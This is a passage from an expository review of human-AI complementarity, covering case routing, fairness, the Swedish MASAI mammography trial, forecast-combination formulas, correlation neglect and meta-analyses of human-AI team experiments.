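Sending every patient of type 1 to the algorithm and every patient of type 2 to the doctor would reduce the average loss further, to 0.275.

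Donahue and colleagues also give a general condition for complementarity. When the AI is the stronger member overall, a rearrangement of their condition gives the size of the team's gain over the AI:

$$\text{gain} = \operatorname{Cov}(w,\ a - h) - E[w]\,(H - A)$$

Here *w* is the human's weight on a type, *a* and *h* are the AI's and the human's losses on it, and *A* and *H* are their overall averages. The covariance is large when the human gets more weight on the types where the AI does relatively badly. The other term is the extra loss from using a member who is weaker on average. In the example, the gain is 0.175 − 0.125 = 0.05.

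A team can succeed even if both members find the same cases hard. In another of Donahue and colleagues' examples, the doctor's losses are 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47. Both do worse on type 1, but the algorithm is much better than the doctor on type 1 and the doctor is much better on type 2. With the same weights as before, the team's average loss is again 0.45. Shared difficulty makes a confidence threshold fail only if the human is no better than the AI on the cases the AI passes on.

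These impossibility results apply to routing but not always to joint decisions, because averaging two estimates that err in opposite directions can violate the assumption about the team's loss. The results also depend on how finely one divides the cases. If the 100 scans count as a single type, the error rates are constant and complementarity looks impossible, but with three types it becomes possible. The relevant types are the ones the router can tell apart. Treating each scan as its own type would make perfect routing look possible, but no one could recognise those types in advance.

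Donahue and colleagues also prove that a complementary team can't do better than the human alone on every type of case. They describe this as at least one group doing worse, but their proof allows for that group doing equally well. In the first example, weighting raises the loss for patients of type 2 from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46, while routing them to the doctor would leave it at 0.35. So if the types correspond to groups of patients, a hospital has a reason to prefer routing, provided it can route accurately.

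Routing can still be unfair in other ways. Mozannar and Sontag tested software that flags offensive tweets, paired with a simulated expert. The software alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.23 between the two rates. The expert's gap was 0.03, but dividing the tweets between the software and the expert by comparing confidence scores raised the team's gap to 0.45. A team can be unfair even if its expert is fair, because routing determines whose tweets the expert sees.

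### Who should decide who decides

Software can route a case before any person has looked at it, which saves the most time. But it has no access to what a patient has just told the doctor. A person who routes cases may know this, but has to judge both their own chance of being right and the AI's.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, tested delegation in both directions in image classification experiments. The AI was more accurate than the people. When the AI chose which images to delegate to people, the team outperformed the AI alone, even if the people were not especially good at the task. The team did not outperform the AI when people chose which images to delegate to it. People tried to delegate sensibly but misjudged which images they could classify correctly themselves. Reluctance to use the AI did not explain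 the result.

This is good evidence for letting software route cases when the human and the AI see the same image, but weaker evidence for doing so in a clinic, where the doctor may know something that makes an apparently routine case unusual. A clinic could let the software route cases by default and let the doctor take back any of them. Mou and colleagues likewise recommend that experts be able to override the software. Software routing also depends on a useful estimate of the AI's accuracy, which GPT-5-mini's confidence scores did not provide in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

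Routing also changes the human's work. A router usually estimates a radiologist's accuracy from a period when the radiologist read every kind of scan. A radiologist who now receives only difficult scans may tire faster or improve with practice, and the old estimate would then be wrong. The clinic would have to keep checking the radiologist's accuracy after it introduced the router.

### The Swedish mammography trial

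The largest test covered here of an AI that allocates human attention is the Swedish MASAI trial. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared AI-supported breast cancer screening with standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard screening, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

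The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial therefore combined the two kinds of complementarity. The risk score determined how many radiologists read each case, as in across-instance complementarity, and the marks contributed to the radiologist's decision on a single case, as in within-instance complementarity. The trial did not use pure routing, because at least one radiologist read every examination and the AI never decided alone.

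AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, according to epocrates, a medical information service. An expert panel reports in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and standard screening found 5.0. The rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

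The percentages count interval cancers as missed, so the published rates imply about 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.8 without. If the rate with AI had also been 1.8, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening would still have raised the share found to about 78%. Finding more cancers at screening therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the improvement, and fewer interval cancers account for the rest. This matters because screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm. The panel thinks the extra detections were a real benefit, since most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

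The trial had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone, so it can't show complementarity in the strict sense. It shows only that radiologists with AI found more cancers, with less work, than two radiologists without it. Because the AI both allocated readers and marked images, the trial also can't show how much each function contributed.

The missing comparison could matter because software can read mammograms well on its own. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system alone on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system found 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, against 95.2%. The percentages of cancers found are lower than in the Swedish trial, partly because the British study followed women for 39 months and so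 counted more later cancers as missed. The two studies also used different software and screened different women, so these results can't replace the missing comparison.

Researchers could estimate the AI's solo performance by running it on the trial's stored mammograms, with its threshold set so that it also cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The estimate would be imperfect because women whom the AI would have recalled but the radiologists did not had no follow-up tests, and some of them may have had undiagnosed cancers. A much larger trial, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, is now starting in England, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its stated aim is to find out whether AI-assisted tools improve early detection, which a comparison with current screening can show without measuring the AI's solo performance.

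## Combining human and AI judgments on the same case

When a radiologist and an AI both judge the same scan, a hospital needs a way to combine their judgments. It can apply a formula to the two answers, or show the AI's answer to the radiologist and let the radiologist decide. The formula is easier to analyse and indicates how much a person could gain by weighing the AI's answer well.

### The best fixed weights

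Suppose a human and an AI estimate house prices, and neither is too high or too low on average. The human's errors have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical size) of $10,000, and the AI's have a standard deviation of $6,000. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.2, so the two have a slight tendency to err in the same direction. If the human has the same weight *w* on every house, the variance of the team's error is

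$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_h^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_a^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_h\sigma_a$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the human's or the AI's errors. The weight that makes this variance smallest is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_a^2 - \rho\,\sigma_h\sigma_a}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_a^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_h\sigma_a}$$

Bates and Granger published this method in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted 2010). In thousands of dollars, the numerator is 36 − 12 = 24 and the denominator is 100 + 36 − 24 = 112, so the best human weight is about 0.21. This weight lowers the error variance from 36 for the AI alone to about 31. Equal weights would give an error variance of 40, because they put too much weight on the less accurate member. Any human weight between 0 and 0.43, which is twice the best weight, improves on the AI alone.

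The numerator is positive only if ρ is below σₐ/σₕ, which is 6/10 here. The table shows how the human's contribution shrinks as ρ approaches that limit.

| Correlation of errors | Best human weight | Variance with best weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.30 | 21.6 | 28 |
| 0 | 0.26 | 26.5 | 34 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 30.9 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 34.4 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 36 | 52 |

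When the error correlation is above 0.6, the formula gives the human's estimate a negative weight. At a correlation of 0.8 the weight is −0.3, so the team should move the AI's estimate away from the human's. This is because, when the errors are so strongly correlated and the human's are larger, a human estimate above the AI's suggests that both are too high. The adjustment would reduce the variance to 32.4. Rastogi and colleagues' framework excludes negative weights, and few teams know their error correlation well enough to use one safely.

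Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, reproduce Bates and Granger's example, in which two statistical methods forecast monthly airline passenger miles for 1953. The methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and averaging their forecasts lowered this to 150. Their errors partly cancelled in the five months when one method was too high and the other too low, but in the other seven both missed in the same direction. Adding half of the previous month's error to each new forecast lowered the mean squared error to 103. A human-AI team could make the same correction if it learned the true answers quickly and its errors persisted from one case to the next.

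### Why a plain average is hard to beat

In theory, combining the two forecasts with the best weights never does worse than using the better forecast alone, but those weights have to be estimated from past cases. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the penalty for errors in the estimated weight as the variance of that weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. In the house example, the difference has a variance of 112. If the estimated weight is typically off by 0.2, the penalty is about 4.5, which cancels most of the gain of 5.1.

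With normally distributed errors, an analyst who estimates the weight by regression from *n* past houses can expect a penalty of 30.9/(*n* − 2). With eight houses, the penalty cancels the expected gain over the AI alone. With 50, it is about 0.6, so estimating the weight should not be a serious obstacle for a hospital or estate agency with decent records, provided that the skills of its staff and software stay the same.

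Estimating the weights has been a more serious obstacle in economic forecasting. In *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, Elliott (2011) took 9,015 groups of three professional forecasters of US economic growth, estimated the best weights on the first two-thirds of each group's record and tested them on the rest. The plain average did better than the estimated weights in more than half of the groups. The forecasters were about equally accurate, and when two members are equally accurate, equal weights are best however correlated their errors are. Estimating the weights could therefore improve the forecasts only a little, and it added noise.

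A human and an AI may differ much more in accuracy than two professional forecasters do. If the human's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the AI's have one of 6, the plain average beats the AI alone only if the errors' correlation is below about 0.07. Correlations that low seem to be rare among people. In Elliott's data, only one of 1,229 pairs of forecasters had negatively correlated errors, and few had a correlation below 0.4. Averaging is a sensible default for a pair of similar skill, but a clearly weaker member needs a smaller weight.

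The formula also assumes that neither member is biased and that errors in either direction are equally bad. If the human always estimates $20,000 too low, the team should add $20,000 to the human's estimate before averaging. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of five decades of research, notes that the best weights change considerably when errors in one direction are worse, as when a missed tumour does more harm than a false alarm.

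### Combining labels and confidence

Labels such as "cat" and "bear" need a different formula. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, combine the human's label with the AI's by finding the true label that best explains both.

Suppose an image-recognition program gives an animal in a blurred photograph a 90% chance of being a cat, 8% of being a bear and 2% of being a dog. A person viewing the same photograph answers "bear" with low confidence. Past data show that the person gives this answer three times as often for a bear as for a cat or a dog. If the two have independent evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the bear's probability by three and rescales the total to 100%. The cat is still the best answer, at 78%. If the person had been highly confident, and such answers were twenty times as common for bears, the bear would lead with 63%. The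 team's answer can therefore depend on each member's confidence as well as on the labels they choose.

Steyvers and colleagues' full model drops the assumption of independence. It gives the human and the machine each a hidden score for every possible label and allows the two sets of scores to be correlated. The machine's scores are visible as probabilities. Few people could state sixteen probabilities for each image, so the model infers the human's scores from the label the person chose and a confidence rating of low, medium or high. It learns its parameters from images with known labels and then applies them to new images.

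The researchers added four levels of noise to 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, collected 28,997 answers from 145 people, and paired these answers with the outputs of five neural networks. The hidden scores of a human and a network correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. Pairing a human with a network is therefore more useful than their solo accuracy suggests.

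Confidence also improved accuracy. On the noisiest images, human-network pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model combined only their labels and 68.6% when it also used the human's confidence. Adding the network's probabilities and a correction for each member's typical mistakes raised this to 74.8%. When the model already had those other sources, the human's confidence added only one percentage point, but asking for it takes so little effort that a team has little reason not to.

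### When a weaker partner still helps

Let *a* be the strength of a member's signal, meaning how far its score for the true label tends to stand above its scores for the wrong ones, and let σ be the scatter in those scores. Steyvers and colleagues show that the accuracy of a human-machine pair rises with

$$r = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{a_H^2 + a_M^2 - 2\,a_H a_M\,\rho}{1 - \rho^2}}$$

The value of *r* is always at least as large as the stronger member's own *a*/σ. The weaker member's vote for a label counts in that label's favour if the ratio of its signal to the stronger member's is greater than ρ. The same condition applied to the house prices, where the ratio was 6/10. With the correlation of 0.33 that Steyvers and colleagues used for their predictions, a human whose signal is 40% as strong as the machine's would still help.

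Steyvers and colleagues, however, call a human-machine pair complementary only if it beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. This rules out the possibility that any second opinion would have done as well. With their correlation of 0.71 between two machines, the formula implies that the human's signal must be at least 72% as strong as the machine's for adding a human to help more than adding another machine. If human and machine errors were uncorrelated, 41% would be enough. A hospital with one good AI might therefore gain from adding a radiologist but gain more from buying a second, different AI.

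In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) replaced the Bayesian model with a simpler one. For a choice between two options, each team member's confidence is entered as a positive number if the member favours one option and a negative number if the member favours the other. A logistic regression learns a weight for each member, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total into a probability. The simpler model runs in seconds, takes any number of members and was more accurate than the Bayesian model.

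They tested it on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts, one real and one with altered results. Three language models were slightly better than human experts at spotting the real one, but adding a human improved every combination of models. When the researchers used only each member's choice and ignored how confident it was, human-model teams no longer reliably beat teams of models. But ignoring confidence did no harm with the noisy photographs, because the networks were nearly always very confident, whether right or wrong.

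Yáñez and colleagues used versions of Llama 2, released in 2023. They avoided the models that performed best on the test because a human can add little to a vastly superior partner. The result shows that a somewhat weaker human can help a model, but it doesn't establish whether the same experts would help a leading model of 2026.

### Combining lists of diagnoses

A doctor facing a new patient chooses from thousands of possible diagnoses, not two or sixteen. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined 40,762 answers from physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Physicians gave one or more diagnoses in order of likelihood, and the models gave five. Software first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then earned a score from every list it appeared on:

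$$\text{score} = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{\text{rank on list } j}$$

The weight *w* reflected accuracy on a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases. If a physician with a weight of 0.5 ranks heart failure first and a model with a weight of 0.6 ranks it second, heart failure scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. It ranks above the model's own first choice, which scores 0.6 if the physician didn't list that diagnosis.

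With one physician and one model, the rule always selects one of their two first choices, ties aside, because a diagnosis that both rank second can score no more than the average of their two weights. A larger group can select a diagnosis that no member ranked first. If three members with equal weights each rank a different diagnosis first but all rank pneumonia second, pneumonia scores one and a half times as much as any of their first choices.

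Adding a single physician improved every model, even though most of the models outperformed the average physician. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, usually in first place. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they also rarely gave the same wrong diagnosis, so right answers accumulated votes faster than wrong ones.

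The gain from adding physicians was smallest for the best model, and all five models date from early 2024 or before. Physicians would probably add less to stronger models. Zöller and colleagues also describe their gains as a likely upper bound, because the editors of the collection may have favoured instructive cases over the straightforward ones that doctors mostly see. The physicians never saw the combined list, so the study measures the gain from combining answers by formula but doesn't test how physicians would use the result.

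### Counting the same evidence twice

In most workplaces, a person combines the judgments after seeing the AI's answer or other assistance, such as a list of candidate answers. People often do this badly. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without one scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points more than the unaided group. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians in which the AI compared its assessment with the clinician's and commented on where they disagreed. Clinicians scored 82% to 85% with the AI and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but the difference between its score and the assisted clinicians' was not statistically significant.

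Combining two opinions is difficult partly because the right method depends on whether they rest on the same evidence. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000 and treatment is worthwhile only if its probability exceeds 50%. A doctor's examination multiplies the odds by 40, which raises the probability to just under 4%. The AI, using entirely different evidence, also arrives at just under 4%. Averaging the two probabilities leaves the patient untreated. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds should be multiplied by 40 twice, or 1,600 in total, which raises the probability to 62%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* uses a rare disease to show that two signals can be worth far more together than separately.

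The opposite mistake is to multiply the odds when the evidence overlaps. Suppose a disease has a 50% probability before any tests. A blood test multiplies the odds by 4 and a physical examination divides them by 6, so a doctor puts the probability at 40% and rules the disease out. The AI has only the blood test and reports 80%. Its report adds no information, but a doctor who treats it as new evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, arrives at 73% and changes the diagnosis. Psychologists and economists call this error correlation neglect.

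Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when it makes an assisted worker less accurate than an unaided one. They describe evidence as a collection of independent cues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the worker already has, and trust, β, is how much of the proper weight the worker gives the AI's evidence. A worker who ignores the overlap adds β times the AI's evidence to their own. Such a worker does worse with the AI than without it if

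$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{\beta}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\tau_A}{\tau_H} < \frac{\beta + 2\lambda - 2}{\beta}$$

where τ is the total strength of the AI's or the human's evidence. The table applies the model to a worker who is right 76.0% of the time alone, trusts the AI fully (β = 1) and already has 90% of its cues.

| AI alone | Worker with AI | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 75.4% | Worker alone |
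| 65% | 75.1% | Worker alone |
| 74% | 76.0% | Worker alone and team tie |
| 77.1% | 76.9% | AI alone |

Improving the AI from 59% to 65% makes the worker slightly less accurate, because a stronger AI gives them more evidence to count twice and little that is new. Improving it further makes the worker more accurate, but eventually the AI does better alone. The team is the best option only in a narrow range of AI accuracy, between the levels where the AI does harm and those where it does better alone. With an overlap of 50%, this range is much wider and the AI never does harm. A worker who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse with the AI than either would alone.

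The harm in the table is small, as the formulas imply it must be. With full trust, double-counting can leave a worker at most about 1.4 percentage points worse off than working alone. Larger losses require overtrust, where the worker gives the AI more than its proper weight. Distrust therefore offers some protection against a weak AI with redundant evidence, but it also wastes a strong AI's advice.

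A bigger model can be just as redundant with a human expert as a smaller one. If a doctor knows 30 of the 100 cues relevant to a disease, and an AI draws its cues at random from the same 100, the doctor will already know 30% of the AI's cues on average, whether the AI has 10 or 60. Reducing this overlap requires different sources of evidence, as in Hemmer and colleagues' house-price experiment, where people saw photographs that the AI lacked.

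### What workers did with two chatbots

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker first answered alone and then saw the response of one of two language models. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI, but the workers did not form a clearly complementary team with either model.

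| | AI alone | Worker with AI | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | 0.13 |

The workers' main problem was giving the AI's evidence too little weight rather than counting it twice. Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave this evidence about 28% of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, assistance can do harm only if the overlap exceeds about 86%, and even in mathematics, where the overlap was highest, it was about 20%. The data also rule out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely. ChatBench therefore supports the claim that people underuse a strong AI, but it doesn't test the model's prediction that a better AI can make people perform worse.

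Some of what looks like distrust of the AI may be a reasonable response to limited information. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence on each question by running the model up to 50 times and counting how often it was right. The workers saw only one conversation, so they could not know that the AI was nearly always right on one question and often wrong on another.

A simulated rule that had this information, along with the worker's stated confidence, followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, while the workers followed it in 70%. The rule raised the team's accuracy to 87.7%, just below that of GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers. The workers could reject some of Llama's bad answers by reading its reasoning, which the rule's two numbers did not reflect.

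### Giving people a useful signal of doubt

*Beyond Accuracy* found that people gain more from an AI whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, a property measured by AUC. In its experiment, 110 participants watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and named the most common of four colours. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time but differed in AUC. A fifth was right only 55% of the time, about as often as the participants, but had an almost perfect AUC.

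The last column of the table shows the result of the formula in *Beyond Accuracy* for an idealised person. This person has the group's average accuracy, is equally sure of every answer, knows exactly how likely the AI is to be right at each confidence level, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People alone | People with AI | Idealised person with AI |
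|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

When the AI's confidence was uninformative, people did little better than if they had copied its answers. When an equally accurate AI gave the most informative confidence, they beat it by 12 percentage points. People did better with the 55% accurate AI than with three of the four more accurate ones, because they knew when to ignore it. They also came within a few points of the idealised person throughout, much better than the ChatBench workers' apparent distrust would suggest.

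The conditions favoured the participants, who learned the right answer after each of the 100 trials and so had many chances to work out what the AI's confidence meant. A radiologist, by contrast, may wait months for a biopsy result or never hear of one. An AUC of 0.99 is also far better than a hospital should expect. Across language models on one reading test, accuracy and AUC tended to rise together, so a buyer will not often have to choose between an accurate AI and an informative one.

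### When nobody knows how reliable the AI is

Every formula so far needs past cases with known answers. A scientist who asks a language model which of several untested experiments will work has no such cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) analyses this situation. The decision-maker knows how reliable their own forecasts are and can see how the AI's forecasts relate to them, since asking the AI is easy. They don't know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. The decision-maker wants a rule that does at least as well as ignoring the AI under every possibility they consider plausible.

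If the scientist knew the AI's reliability exactly, almost any new information would help. Even the house estimator whose errors had a correlation of 0.8 with the AI's was useful when given a negative weight. Without knowing the AI's reliability, the scientist can't tell whether to move towards its forecast or away from it. Byun and Wilder prove that moving towards it is safe if the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with the scientist's.

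The safe rule uses only the surprising part of the AI's forecast. Suppose the scientist expects a new teaching method to raise test scores by 4 points. When the scientist forecasts 4, the AI usually forecasts about 5, but this time it forecasts 9. The surprise is 4 points, and the scientist adds a small fraction of it, perhaps a tenth, to get 4.4. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to run the experiment, the corresponding rule reverses the scientist's decision only when that would be an improvement under every plausible level of AI reliability.

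If the errors may be positively correlated, a guaranteed improvement is possible only when

$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two members' errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth θ. The fraction is the share of the variation in the human's forecasts, φ, that is error. If half of that variation is error, γ must be less than half of δ, and if only a tenth is error, as for an excellent forecaster, γ must be less than a tenth of δ. Better forecasters can therefore tolerate less shared error before the AI's advice might make their forecasts worse.

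Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and AI errors, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.22 on 43 survey experiments in social science. They tried to lower these correlations by changing the model's instructions, such as by asking it to argue against the obvious answer. Only one of their 12 combinations of instructions and task, contrarian instructions on the survey experiments, made the correlation negative. The model's own forecasts became less accurate, but combining them with the human forecasts reduced error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

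The ForecastBench correlation calls for caution because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514. If they are probabilities of yes-or-no events, answering 50% every time would give an error of 0.25, so something about the forecasts or their scoring is unusual. Rescaling the human forecasts to match past outcomes cut their error to 0.154, and adding the AI lowered it to 0.153 at best. On the survey experiments, rescaling alone halved the human error. In both datasets, correcting people's systematic over- or underestimates reduced error far more than combining their forecasts with a language model's.

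## What experiments with human-AI teams have found

In most experiments on human-AI teams, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, without a formula to combine the two judgments. Researchers have run enough of these experiments to average the results. In 2026, two large studies tested both routing and assistance on the same questions.

### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They searched 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. Some experiments scored accuracy and others error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every comparison to Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation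 of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

People working with an AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The table compares teams with that better member.

| Comparisons | Team's lead over the better member (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
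| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing from fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Subtasks assigned in advance | +0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

Teams did well when the person was better at the task than the AI, and badly when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment in which people did different tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

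Picking at random between the two answers would have given about 64% accuracy on the reviews and 77% on the birds, halfway between the scores of people alone and the AI alone. People therefore chose better than chance on both tasks. On the reviews, this did not make up for how often their own answers were wrong. Campagner and colleagues observed a similar pattern in seven clinical datasets and describe a "dominance trap" when the AI performs very well.

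This pattern matters more now than in 2023 because AI now outperforms people on many more tasks. If teams still work in the same way, the average today could be worse than −0.23. But results varied widely between experiments, and sampling error explains only about 2% of that variation, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence, which researchers have studied heavily, made no detectable difference overall.

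Only 34 comparisons involved creating content, so the gain on those tasks is uncertain, although it differed significantly from the loss on decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that journals favour studies in which the AI helps people, so the estimate of 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the comparison between the team and its better member.

The meta-analysis can't show whether routing works better than joint judgment. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned subtasks to the person and the AI in advance, and the confidence interval for their results is too wide to support a conclusion. These experiments also split each case into subtasks, whereas routing assigns whole cases to either the person or the AI.

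### Feedback and explanations

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers. They argue that the verdict was too pessimistic because most experiments gave people little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave any participants such feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who didn't.

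Berger and colleagues therefore had to compare different studies. The table gives the team's lead over its better member, again as Hedges' *g*, with 95% intervals.

| Comparisons | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Only those where the AI explained its advice | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The clearest result is that teams did worse than their better member when people saw explanations but never learned the right answers. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and without feedback people have no way to discover this. The data favoured an effect of feedback by about 21 to 1 when the AI explained its advice, but feedback made no clear difference when it didn't.

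The evidence that feedback and explanations together produce complementarity is weaker, because it rests on 24 comparisons and the interval includes zero. Studies that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the earlier meta-analysis's factors in turn, and the direction of the effect held, but this can't rule out unrecorded differences. However, most studies report one average for the whole session, which may understate what feedback can do because it includes the early cases, before people had learned anything.

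The Max Planck Institute for Human Development led the reanalysis. In an October 2026 press release from Max Planck Neuroscience, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, notes that a chatbot's answers can be wrong and so can't serve as independent feedback. He also warns that people who hand mental work to AI may learn less or lose skills.

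The reanalysis doesn't separate routing from joint judgment either, since it covers only people who received advice. Its case for optimism concerns within-instance complementarity.

### Restocking with a language model

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* describes an experiment in which people had both explanations and feedback. In a classroom, 69 participants managed the stock of a product over many periods. In each period, they placed an order and then saw how much customers wanted. Each participant played three games based on real demand data, with authority divided differently in each. The score is a standardised measure of profit.

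| Who decides each order | Score |
|---|---|
| Conventional algorithm | 0.38 |
| Language model, given the algorithm's recommendation | 0.48 |
| Person, given the algorithm's recommendation | 0.47 |
| Person, given the language model's recommendation and reasoning | 0.53 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.46 |

In the best team, which gained about 10%, people added value by stepping in when the model was wrong about the situation, for example when it failed to detect that an order had been lost. When the same people could only give the model general guidance, they did not improve on its results. Their contribution seems to have depended on seeing each order and being able to change it.

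The result fits Berger and colleagues' account, but the experiment didn't test it, because everyone could see the demand. People and the model were also about equally good, which may matter. The paper cites an earlier study of four supply-chain companies, where small human adjustments to a forecast tended to make it worse and large ones to improve it. People may make large adjustments mainly when they know something specific.

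An average gain could occur even if no individual outperformed both the model and their own unaided score, because weaker participants might have copied the model while stronger ones ignored it. The paper therefore compares the full distribution of scores with and without the model. If 70% of people beat the model's solo score with its help, but only 30% do so unaided, then at least 40% must do better with the model than either they or it would alone. For the three games, the paper puts this minimum at 30% to 60% of participants.

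### Routing across different kinds of questions

Nobody in the inventory game routed orders to one member or the other, but researchers who want people to check the work of AI systems have tested routing more directly. In *Human-AI complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) began with fact-checking. Xu and colleagues, who used the results to plan their own experiment, report that the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, people alone 80.6%, and a hybrid of the two 89.3%. The hybrid made about 13% fewer errors than the AI alone.

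Xu and colleagues tested whether this would hold for other tasks. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including searchable facts, long reading passages, graduate-level science and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. More than 420 people recruited online answered them. GPT-5-mini was so accurate on one set of factual questions (98.3%) that the researchers left that set out of the routing tests.

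Each routing rule compared the confidence of the AI, the person or both with a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds on 40% of the remaining questions and tested them on the other 952. The best rules got four more answers right than the AI alone (69.3% against 68.9%), which is the gain mentioned earlier. Three of the four were answers to questions about searchable facts, and one was to a science question. On every other type of question, those rules did no better than the AI alone.

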